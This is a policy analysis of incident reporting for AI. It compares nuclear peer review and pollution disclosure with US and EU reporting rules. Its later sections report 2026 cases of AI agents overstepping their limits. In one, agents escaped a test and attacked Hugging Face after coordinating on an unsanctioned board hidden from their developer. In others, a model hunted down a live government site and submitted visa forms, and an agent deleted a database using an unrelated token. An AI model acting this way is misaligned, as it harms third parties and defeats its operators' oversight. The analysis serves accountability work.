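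The plant receives a written list of strengths and weaknesses and a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a "substantially reduced" margin to nuclear safety). INPO gives the rating privately to the company's chief executive. The company has to commit to specific fixes, and the next team checks whether they worked.

An executive can use the ratings to see how a plant measures up to current standards, but not to follow a trend. INPO raised its standards over the years, and the number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed roughly constant even though INPO believed that plants were improving. An AI rating whose standard moves with the best current practice would have the same weakness.

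INPO uses shared indicators to track trends. Jeff Place, the executive who leads its work with operators, explained in an interview that INPO collects data on events, equipment and each plant's power output (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). A station with three reactors can compare them with one another, and its head office can compare the station with the whole industry. All the stations INPO deals with, including those abroad, have reported the same data only since about 2023, more than four decades after INPO began.

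INPO also sorts stations into four levels of attention. Just under 70% need only the lowest level, and the aim is to raise that share to 90% by 2030. Another target is to halve the number of "consequential events", which INPO regards as precursors to more serious ones, over the ten years from 2020. Place said that the industry had beaten its target every year, but gave no event counts.

### From a shared problem to a fix

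Pooled data can reveal a problem that the staff of a single plant would not notice. In the early 2000s, unplanned reactor shutdowns caused by faults in the main generator rose from an average of two a year to about five. The country had roughly 100 reactors, so each would have had one such shutdown every 50 years on average at the old rate and one every 20 years at the new rate. An operator with two or three reactors could not have detected the increase from its own data.

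In 2004 INPO began sending specialist teams to look at how plants maintained and monitored their generators. Three years later it could report only that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve. This is weak evidence that the teams helped, because an unusually bad run may have ended by itself.

INPO can follow up a single event more thoroughly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed the plant's poor safety culture, meaning that staff and managers hadn't given safety enough priority. It sent recommendations to all other plants, where managers had to discuss the case, assess their own organisation and resolve any abnormal signs they couldn't readily explain. INPO's evaluators then checked what each plant had done.

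The AI cases so far lack that last step. Nobody visits other hosting companies to see whether they have copied Railway's 48-hour delay.

Davis-Besse is also evidence against INPO's approach. INPO had been evaluating plants for about two decades by then, but its regular inspections and private ratings had not stopped a member from letting the corrosion become so severe.

### Why chief executives take notice

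Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence more to the involvement of chief executives and tough private peer reviews than to penalties or public embarrassment. The executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting about plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

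Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, reached a similar view from well over a hundred interviews. He describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and treats INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. His title refers to the risk that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all operators, which gives careful operators a selfish reason to put pressure on careless ones. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which firms hold one another to common standards.

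Insurance adds to that pressure. Many operators belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer, and have authorised it to read their evaluation reports. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to improve, which would make insurance harder to get, but it had never needed to by 2007. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, also points to the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents. It in effect makes plants insure one another, so a large accident at one would cost the others money.

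INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the NRC. If INPO's staff find a defect or violation that federal law requires the plant to report, they tell the plant's managers. If the plant doesn't report it, INPO must make sure that someone does. An executive who ignores INPO's private criticism therefore risks facing the same criticism later from an agency that can shut the plant down. It's hard to tell how much each of these pressures contributes, because every operator has faced all of them together.

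### How much did the plants improve?

INPO's 2007 report compares the industry with what it was in the early 1980s. A scram is a rapid emergency shutdown of the reactor, and the capacity factor is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power.

| Indicator | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63% (typical plant) | Above 91% (median) |
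| Automatic scrams per plant per year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |
| Industrial accident rate | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |

These changes are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show what INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits later improvements to the operators' own culture, the NRC, INPO and rules focused on the largest risks. Operators also replaced worn-out steam generators, which INPO lists as a cause of better performance. A reactor that is shut down sells no electricity, so companies had a strong commercial reason to avoid scrams even without INPO.

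The indicators also differ in how closely they track safety. Capacity factor mainly measures output, and a company could raise it for a while by putting off maintenance. Operators could lower the count of automatic scrams by shutting the reactor down by hand just before the automatic system would have. The event reports can be used to check for this, because the NRC's rule covers both manual and automatic shutdowns. Radiation dose is harder to dispute, but it measures danger to workers rather than the chance of a serious accident.

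Exposure is much less of a problem for nuclear plants than for driverless cars. The industry has few reactors, and the NRC uses operating data from INPO's data system to oversee it.

### The case against private ratings

People who live near a nuclear plant can read its event reports but not INPO's evaluation of how well the plant is run. Members have to keep the evaluations confidential, and they avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits. The NRC has some access, because INPO encourages plants to let the agency read their results on site.

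The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued under freedom-of-information law for INPO reports that the NRC held. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 1992, holding that the agency could keep voluntarily supplied information confidential if the supplier wouldn't normally publish it.

INPO argues that plants speak more openly in private. Even if that's right, secrecy makes the system hard to evaluate. A researcher with access to the ratings could test whether plants rated 3 or 4 went on to have more serious events than plants rated 1, and whether Davis-Besse had a poor rating before 2002. Without the ratings, much of the published evidence that INPO works comes from INPO itself. INPO also wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), the US government's latest report to other countries under that convention.

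A regulator could solve much of this problem by publishing the old ratings after, say, ten years. By then, most of the executives would have left their posts, and researchers would learn whether the ratings predicted anything.

### Publishing pollution without limiting it

In 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Industrial plants above a certain size have to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of each listed chemical they released to air, water or land. The EPA publishes the figures for each plant, but the law doesn't require any plant to release less.

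The first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, for 1987, came out in June 1989. The inventory now covers more than 21,000 plants, according to ProPublica. Plants report yearly totals that include routine pollution, so they have something to report even when nothing has gone wrong. This makes it easy to spot a missing report from a plant that filed the year before.

According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution* (2012), reported releases fell by 30% between 2001 and 2010 (about 4% a year), but the industry's estimates sometimes dramatically understate pollution. The period also starts 12 years after the inventory was first published, so the fall can't show how firms first reacted to being named in it.

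### What investors did with the figures

Studies of share prices come closer to measuring that first reaction. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, compared with what the wider market would have predicted. This is a small loss for a large chemical company, but it suggests that investors learned something new.

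Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. The threat of embarrassment is a plausible reason. However, companies with unusually bad figures in one year tend to have better ones later whatever investors do, and the heavy polluters may have had the cheapest cuts available.

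A third study, *Toxics Release Information* (Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, 1998), looked at chemical companies as new release figures came out each year. Companies whose shares lost value then released less at their own plants but sent more waste elsewhere, and the total amount of toxic waste hardly changed. Investors had put pressure on the figure people watched, and the companies seem to have lowered it partly by moving the waste.

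### Did less pollution reach the air?

A plant doesn't have to measure its releases for the inventory. If it has no suitable measurements readily available, the EPA requires "reasonable estimates". Suppose a plant uses 1 million pounds of solvent a year and estimates that 2% evaporates. It reports 20,000 pounds. If its engineers then decide that 1.4% is a better estimate, its reported releases fall 30% to 14,000 pounds, even though its actual releases haven't changed.

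De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the reports against the EPA's air monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions in the air.

The study also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural collections of numbers, first digits follow Benford's law, which gives the expected share for each digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), falling from 30.1% for 1 to 4.6% for 9. People who make up or guess numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton expected that where first digits became steadily rarer from 1 to 9 in the monitors' readings, they would do the same in the plants' reports, but the reports for lead and nitric acid didn't show this decline.

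Both chemicals were heavily regulated, so plants had more reason to report low figures. The digit test can't show dishonesty, though, since crude estimates and rounding can also produce odd patterns. The comparison with monitors is limited because a monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, including traffic and plants too small to report, so it might miss a factory's real cut if another source got worse. Together, the two tests are good evidence that reported cuts overstate real ones in some cases, but they don't measure the overall size of the overstatement.

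Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica's reporters once found EPA data that seemed to show flagrant misconduct and a serious danger to health at one plant, then learned that neither was real. A public ranking based on that data would have penalized the plant for a mistake on a form.

EPA's *TRI Data Quality* says the agency checks reports by calling the plants with the largest releases, the largest changes since the previous year, or suspiciously low air releases of chemicals that evaporate easily. This should catch a misplaced decimal point. But a medium-sized plant that underestimates its releases by half every year would show no sudden change, so the calls could easily miss it.

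Outside measurements can also be gamed. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines whether local governments skip air monitoring on days when they expect the air to be bad. It compares gaps in the readings with public alerts, which rely on the governments' own pollution forecasts. If the gaps cluster on alert days, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

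Even where pollution really fell, the inventory may have contributed little. The Clean Air Act limited emissions of many of the same chemicals, especially after Congress strengthened it in 1990. Factories also closed or produced less, notably during the 2008–2009 recession. To isolate the effect of publication, a researcher would need data from before and after publication on chemicals that plants had to report but that no other law had recently restricted. The share-price studies are the best evidence that publication mattered, but not every reported cut should be treated as a success, because plants shifted some waste off site.

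### Two ways to make firms care

| | Nuclear operators and INPO | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Events, equipment, output and the quality of management | Pounds of each listed chemical |
| Who sees the comparison | Operators and their insurer; the NRC sees some results | Everyone |
| Why firms respond | Peers, insurance, fear of a shared crisis, the NRC | Investors, neighbours, journalists |
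| How a firm could game it | Prepare for inspections; favour the indicators over safety | Change the estimate; send waste elsewhere |
| Who can check the results | Visiting experts | Anyone with independent measurements |

INPO's inspectors can see problems that no count includes, such as managers who ignore a strange reading. But they are expensive, and INPO's 2007 budget came to about $3 million for each of its 27 members. A public inventory costs much less per firm and doesn't depend on the firms' goodwill, but it works only for what firms can express as a number.

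A comparison of firms depends heavily on the measure used. A pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another, and a large, clean factory can release more than a small, dirty one. An AI inventory that ranked deployers by total incidents would have both faults. It would count a garbled email the same as a deleted database, and it could make a careful deployer that uses AI heavily look worse than a careless one that uses it little.

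### Are AI deployers hostages of each other?

An accident in one AI system can harm other companies if they use the same model. If a coding agent deletes one customer's database, every other customer has a reason to want the details. But switching to a different agent is much easier than replacing a reactor, so customers have less reason to spend years improving the one they share.

Shared blame is weaker still in AI. A hospital that uses AI to write notes would lose little if a robotaxi company had a bad crash. Even within one industry, the damage may stay with the company responsible. After California suspended Cruise in 2023, Waymo kept its permission to operate and later expanded, so it may have gained from a rival's accident, as nuclear operators rarely did.

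The developers of the most advanced models come closer to the nuclear case. There are only a few of them, and a disaster involving one could bring restrictions on all. But they also compete directly for customers and have valuable secrets to protect. The established operators that founded INPO had less to hide from one another, though INPO now faces a similar problem with the start-ups designing new reactors. According to Gallier, some of them worry about their intellectual property, and INPO is drafting confidentiality agreements so they can talk.

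Thousands of deployers are too many to meet together, and a bank would learn little from inspecting a taxi company. Smaller groups would make more sense, such as hospitals that use the same kind of note-taking tool. Nuclear power offers a precedent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. Members of each group would still need a reason to take their peers' criticism seriously, and most AI deployers have neither a common insurer that reads their evaluations nor a regulator that can readily stop them from using AI.

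An insurer could apply some of that pressure even without a law. It could require a deployer to accept a visit from experienced staff at other firms, and charge more if the deployer refused to fix the problems they found.

Publishing each firm's figures would work better for large developers and cloud companies than for small deployers. Many small firms have no share price and no journalists following them. Large suppliers have customers who compare them with their rivals, and a published yearly rate of unapproved deletions might affect what those customers buy.

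A company's count of its AI failures would be harder to check than a chemical release. A factory can estimate how much solvent escaped by subtracting what left in products and waste from what it bought. The number of AI failures can't be calculated this way, and a company with poor logs could report very few in good faith. A regulator would need something like the EPA's air monitors, run by someone other than the reporting company.

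Hosting companies could do this for some kinds of incident. A deployer like PocketOS might never report a deletion that it reversed, but a host like Railway could count the volumes its customers ask it to restore each month. That count would include ordinary human mistakes, just as an air monitor picks up pollution from traffic. But if deployers reported half as many deletions as last year while requests to restore data stayed the same, the regulator would know to check the logs before crediting deployers with an improvement.

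## US rules and the AI agent incidents of 2026

An outside count of failures is useful only if there are reports to compare it with, and US law so far requires very few reports about AI. California has required developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. During the summer of 2026, AI agents from several of these developers escaped from tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these breakouts has clearly met the three states' definition of a reportable incident.

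### What California counts as critical

California's law, SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only well-funded companies can afford. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds.

| Kind | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone accesses, changes or takes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury |
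| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Of the kinds of "critical safety incident" the law defines, only the one that covers a model deceiving its developer can apply before anyone is harmed.

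The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a rival developer or a journalist can't request them. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services has to publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and leaves out the companies' names.

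A summary like this worked for airlines because 41 of them contributed data on millions of flights, but California's covers only a few companies and events that should almost never happen. If the office receives one report in a year, any detail that would help another developer may also reveal whose model it was. The office also won't be able to calculate an incident rate, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how much people use their models.

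### New York and Illinois: less time, same events

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Critical safety incident | California's definition | Essentially California's definition |

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had its own trigger, which was death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition.

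The shared definition makes reports easier to pool, since three states will be collecting them on the same kind of event. But a developer may have to report one event to all three, so the states would need a common incident number. The states have also copied the high threshold, and a 72-hour deadline makes little difference if hardly any events qualify.

Illinois adds a requirement that large developers undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If auditors read the incident logs, they could check whether the developer left out anything reportable.

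### The deployer duty that Colorado dropped

All three laws apply to developers. Colorado came closer to imposing a general reporting duty on deployers. Its 2024 AI act would have required them to tell the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, had discriminated illegally. The legislature postponed the act until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law on automated decisions that doesn't include this duty.

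PocketOS, the car-rental software firm whose database an AI agent deleted, wouldn't have to report the deletion under any of the three state laws. Anthropic, which made the model, wouldn't have to report it either, because nobody was hurt.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's rules by arguing for independent reporting that also covers agents outside the largest labs. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Developers usually can't see what their models do on somebody else's machine, so if only developers have to report, the person who knows about an incident has no duty to report it.

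### Five incidents and their dates

In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, its agents got past the company's internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it.

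Two incidents involved Anthropic's models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the other incident, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

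| Incident | Happened | Detected | Reached the affected party | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | – | – | July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | – | About a month before the government heard | About a month after detection | By 23 September |
| Gemini and three companies | Summer | – | – | After nearly two months |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
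| Anthropic and the police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

A dash means the date is missing from the accounts by Fischer and Presta, Hoefer, and Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A standard form with four date fields would have supplied most of the missing dates.

According to the available dates, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before it told the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. A 72-hour deadline for telling the affected party would have required notice nearly four weeks earlier.

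Most of the delay in reporting the visa forms came before anyone at Anthropic noticed them. The May application went undetected for about four months, and Anthropic then took roughly one or two weeks to tell the State Department. Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline but may have met a 15-day one. A deadline that starts at detection could have shortened the total delay by about two weeks at most.

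The state deadlines apply to reports made to the state, so they wouldn't have helped Philadelphia's police directly. Even if the false tip had been reportable and Anthropic had reported it on time, the police wouldn't have heard about it until Anthropic or a state official decided to tell them.

The time between an incident and its detection could be a useful benchmark. A developer that usually takes 60 days to detect incidents could ask one that takes five how it finds them so quickly, and neither would have to disclose how many tasks its agents run. The average would have to exclude old incidents found in a special search, because otherwise a company that went back through a year of logs would look worse than one that never checked.

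### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for a while, but the law counts loss of control, like theft or tampering, only when it causes death or injury, and none was reported. The damage was also far less than the law requires for a catastrophe.

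It is less clear whether the agents' behavior counts as deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents that coordinate out of their developer's sight are arguably subverting its monitoring.

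But the law also requires proof that the agents used deceptive techniques against the developer and that catastrophic risk materially increased. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which makes both harder to establish. The exception for tests is a weaker defence for OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception, and this one tested cybersecurity skills.

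The deception clause is therefore the only one that could have caught the attack early, and it depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first and has an obvious interest in concluding that the risk hasn't risen much. A trigger such as "an agent reached a system outside the test without permission" would leave much less room for argument.

Although the attack fell below the reporting threshold, California sued OpenAI over it in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

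Most of these events would not have triggered other US disclosure rules either. Merken and Scarcella explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That rule could apply to Google's parent company, but the hacking of three firms may not matter much to investors in a company that size. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, but most of the reported AI breakouts exposed none. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell the public.

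### "Not optional," but without a penalty

The federal government had preferred cooperation to rules. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the White House announced an executive order and an accord with leading AI companies in late September 2026, and that the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it. The administration, which now calls advanced AI "super intelligence" (SI), also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

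Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the task force's first action. On 9 October its leaders declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it left penalties and enforcement unclear.

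The statement also doesn't define an incident. A company with 300 test runs in which an agent did something unexpected can't tell whether it has to report all 300, one or none. Without a fixed deadline, it is also hard to prove that a report came late, even though "immediately" sounds stricter than 72 hours.

A few days later the task force adopted its charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force began work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Counting from the first meeting, the deadline would fall in mid-February 2027.

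The reporting process was "not optional" in October, but by mid-November the task force had softened its approach. It advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report critical security incidents voluntarily. These details deserve some caution because they come from a post on a software company's news page, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (Ketan, 2026). Michael was still working with companies on a standard way to report.

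The offer resembles the FAA's promise to pilots. Neither prevents private lawsuits, so customers and hacked companies can still sue. The AI arrangements also lack a separation as clear as the one between NASA and the FAA.

Staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for advanced AI, have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A company might hesitate to send a frank account of a failure to a centre so close to the officials who threatened it in October.

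### An incident without any harm

CAISSI, which belongs to the standards agency NIST, published voluntary guidance in mid-October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two terms that would catch far more than the state laws do:

- A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures meant to keep humans in charge. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
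- A *control near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Under the guidance, an agent's obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

The visa form incident fits the definition well, because the operator had told the model to use a practice copy. The Hugging Face attack also fits. The PocketOS deletion probably does too, since the definition allows for implicit limits and nobody had told the agent to use a token from an unrelated file.

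The guidance also weakens Amazon's argument that a misconfigured role, not its coding agent Kiro, was to blame for its outage. It lists exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as a possible control incident, so human error wouldn't automatically exclude such an event from the count. Analysts would still need to know whether anyone had instructed Kiro to take those actions.

Control incidents are useful for a benchmark because they don't depend on harm. A company can often see from its logs that an agent left its permitted area, but it may take months to learn whether anyone was harmed. There would also be many more events to compare. However, an operator that lets its agents do almost anything will record few control incidents, and a rule on reporting breaches of a deployer's own limits has the same drawback.

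The agencies also need to settle on one definition of a control incident. In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent escaped from its test environment but the company stopped it before it reached anything outside, that would be an incident under the guidance but might not be under the press release. The guidance leaves a severity scale for future work, so companies must decide for themselves which actions are "significant".

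Three of the ten practices concern what to do with the information: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance gives companies channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

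### What other firms could learn

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, aimed at learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event. The state laws require incident reporting, but most of what other firms learned in 2026 came from information sharing.

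The clearest benefit was that companies knew what to look for. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. A single public account led developers to other incidents without any statistics or a common reporting form.

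Anthropic's account of the visa forms is specific enough for other developers to use. They can check whether their own agents look for the real website when a practice copy fails, and they can search old logs for forms submitted to live government sites. The PocketOS agent also worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, so two companies' accounts of different tasks point to the same weakness.

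Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Other developers could copy this immediately, and it should prevent this kind of incident while it lasts. But some agents need realistic practice on the web before customers use them, so with a permanent ban, their first failures might just happen in customers' hands instead. It would be more useful to know whether a narrower precaution, such as a short list of permitted websites, works as well.

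In its apology to Australia, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. Other firms could adopt a two-stage procedure like the one in European aviation, sending a short notice first and the analysis later. They could also find out in advance whom to contact at a government agency, so that the notice doesn't end up in a public inbox.

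*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the test failures came from faulty testing environments, and that companies could have prevented them by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. If this is right, developers need to apply what security engineers already know, and they can do so without many more incident reports. A legislature could require this now instead of waiting for data.

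It's impossible to tell from the public accounts how far he's right, because companies chose which incidents to describe and how much to say about the causes. If every report had to include the failed control and any existing standard that covered it, analysts could count how many incidents each standard covered. If one standard covered 80 of 100 incidents, that would be a strong case for making it binding, and the other 20 would show where AI agents need new standards.

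### What a compulsory report would have added

Voluntary reporting leaves out companies that prefer not to disclose incidents. Google told the public about Gemini's three hacks only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In September, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). That is more than most developers have offered, but OpenAI still decides what to report.

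Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that researchers at the AI companies think it's possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes happened over the summer. If there were 500 and the public knows of 20, reporting completeness is 4%, close to the 5% at one English hospital. A legal duty to report would make it riskier for a company to stay silent about the escapes it knew of and give it less reason to fear being the only one reporting, but it wouldn't reveal escapes that nobody had detected.

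GovAI says that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their narrow scope left important questions open. It proposes requiring independent investigations of serious cases. At least one regulator did receive a formal report, since OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident.

Other developers wouldn't necessarily learn more if reporting were compulsory. If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have sent California a confidential report and published nothing. Its rivals might then have waited until 2027 for an anonymous summary, instead of reading OpenAI's public technical report and METR's investigation within weeks. The state would also need to quickly send a description of the failure to everyone who might have the same problem, as NASA does with its aviation alerts.

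After its May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, NIST listed the sharing of incident information and clearer roles for developers, deployers and users as future work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

Like the state laws, the voluntary accounts leave out exposure, meaning the number of comparable runs. A developer that found five real visa applications in its own logs couldn't tell whether its agents were better or worse than Anthropic's without knowing how many test runs produced Anthropic's 20. One extra field for the number of comparable runs would let the developer compare the two rates.

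## The EU AI Act: reporting duties that arrive in stages

OpenAI sent its formal report on the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and OpenAI filed under the one already in force, which covers developers of those models. The other covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide how urgently a patient needs care, and would apply to far more companies. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that this second duty depends on, so it is about a year away.

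### High-risk systems

Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report every "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it happened. Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
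- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One badly injured patient is enough to require a report under the EU AI Act, while California's law is much narrower. Many of the EU Act's terms are vague or undefined, as DLA Piper notes, and industry has complained about this. Two hospitals could disagree about whether a four-hour delay did "serious" harm, and their incident counts would then differ even if their patients fared equally well.

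Under the Commission's draft guidance, an infringement of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. One example is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from certain regions. A single bank might see only a few odd refusals, so the developer may be the only company able to notice the pattern, and only if it collects complaints from all its customers.

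Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer can't reach the developer, it must take over the developer's reporting duty. If it has reason to think that normal use puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must warn the developer and the authority and stop using the system.

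This goes further than the US state laws, but it still wouldn't cover PocketOS, because the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include coding agents.

### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

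That phrase is vague. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply, replaces it with fixed deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. A developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets the same obligation.

| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | Most capable models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
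| Widespread infringement, roughly an illegal practice that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest permitted dates. Under Article 73, the developer must report as soon as it has established that its system probably contributed to the incident, and the deadline is counted from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Both tracks allow a short first report followed by the analysis, much as European aviation does. Signatories of the Code must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep their records for five years.

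Reports under the Code should also include a root-cause analysis and any related patterns the developer has noticed, including data on near misses. These details make the Code more useful for finding good practice than the state laws. Those laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

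### When each duty applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, changed several of the dates.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Deployers report on high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and emergency triage (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
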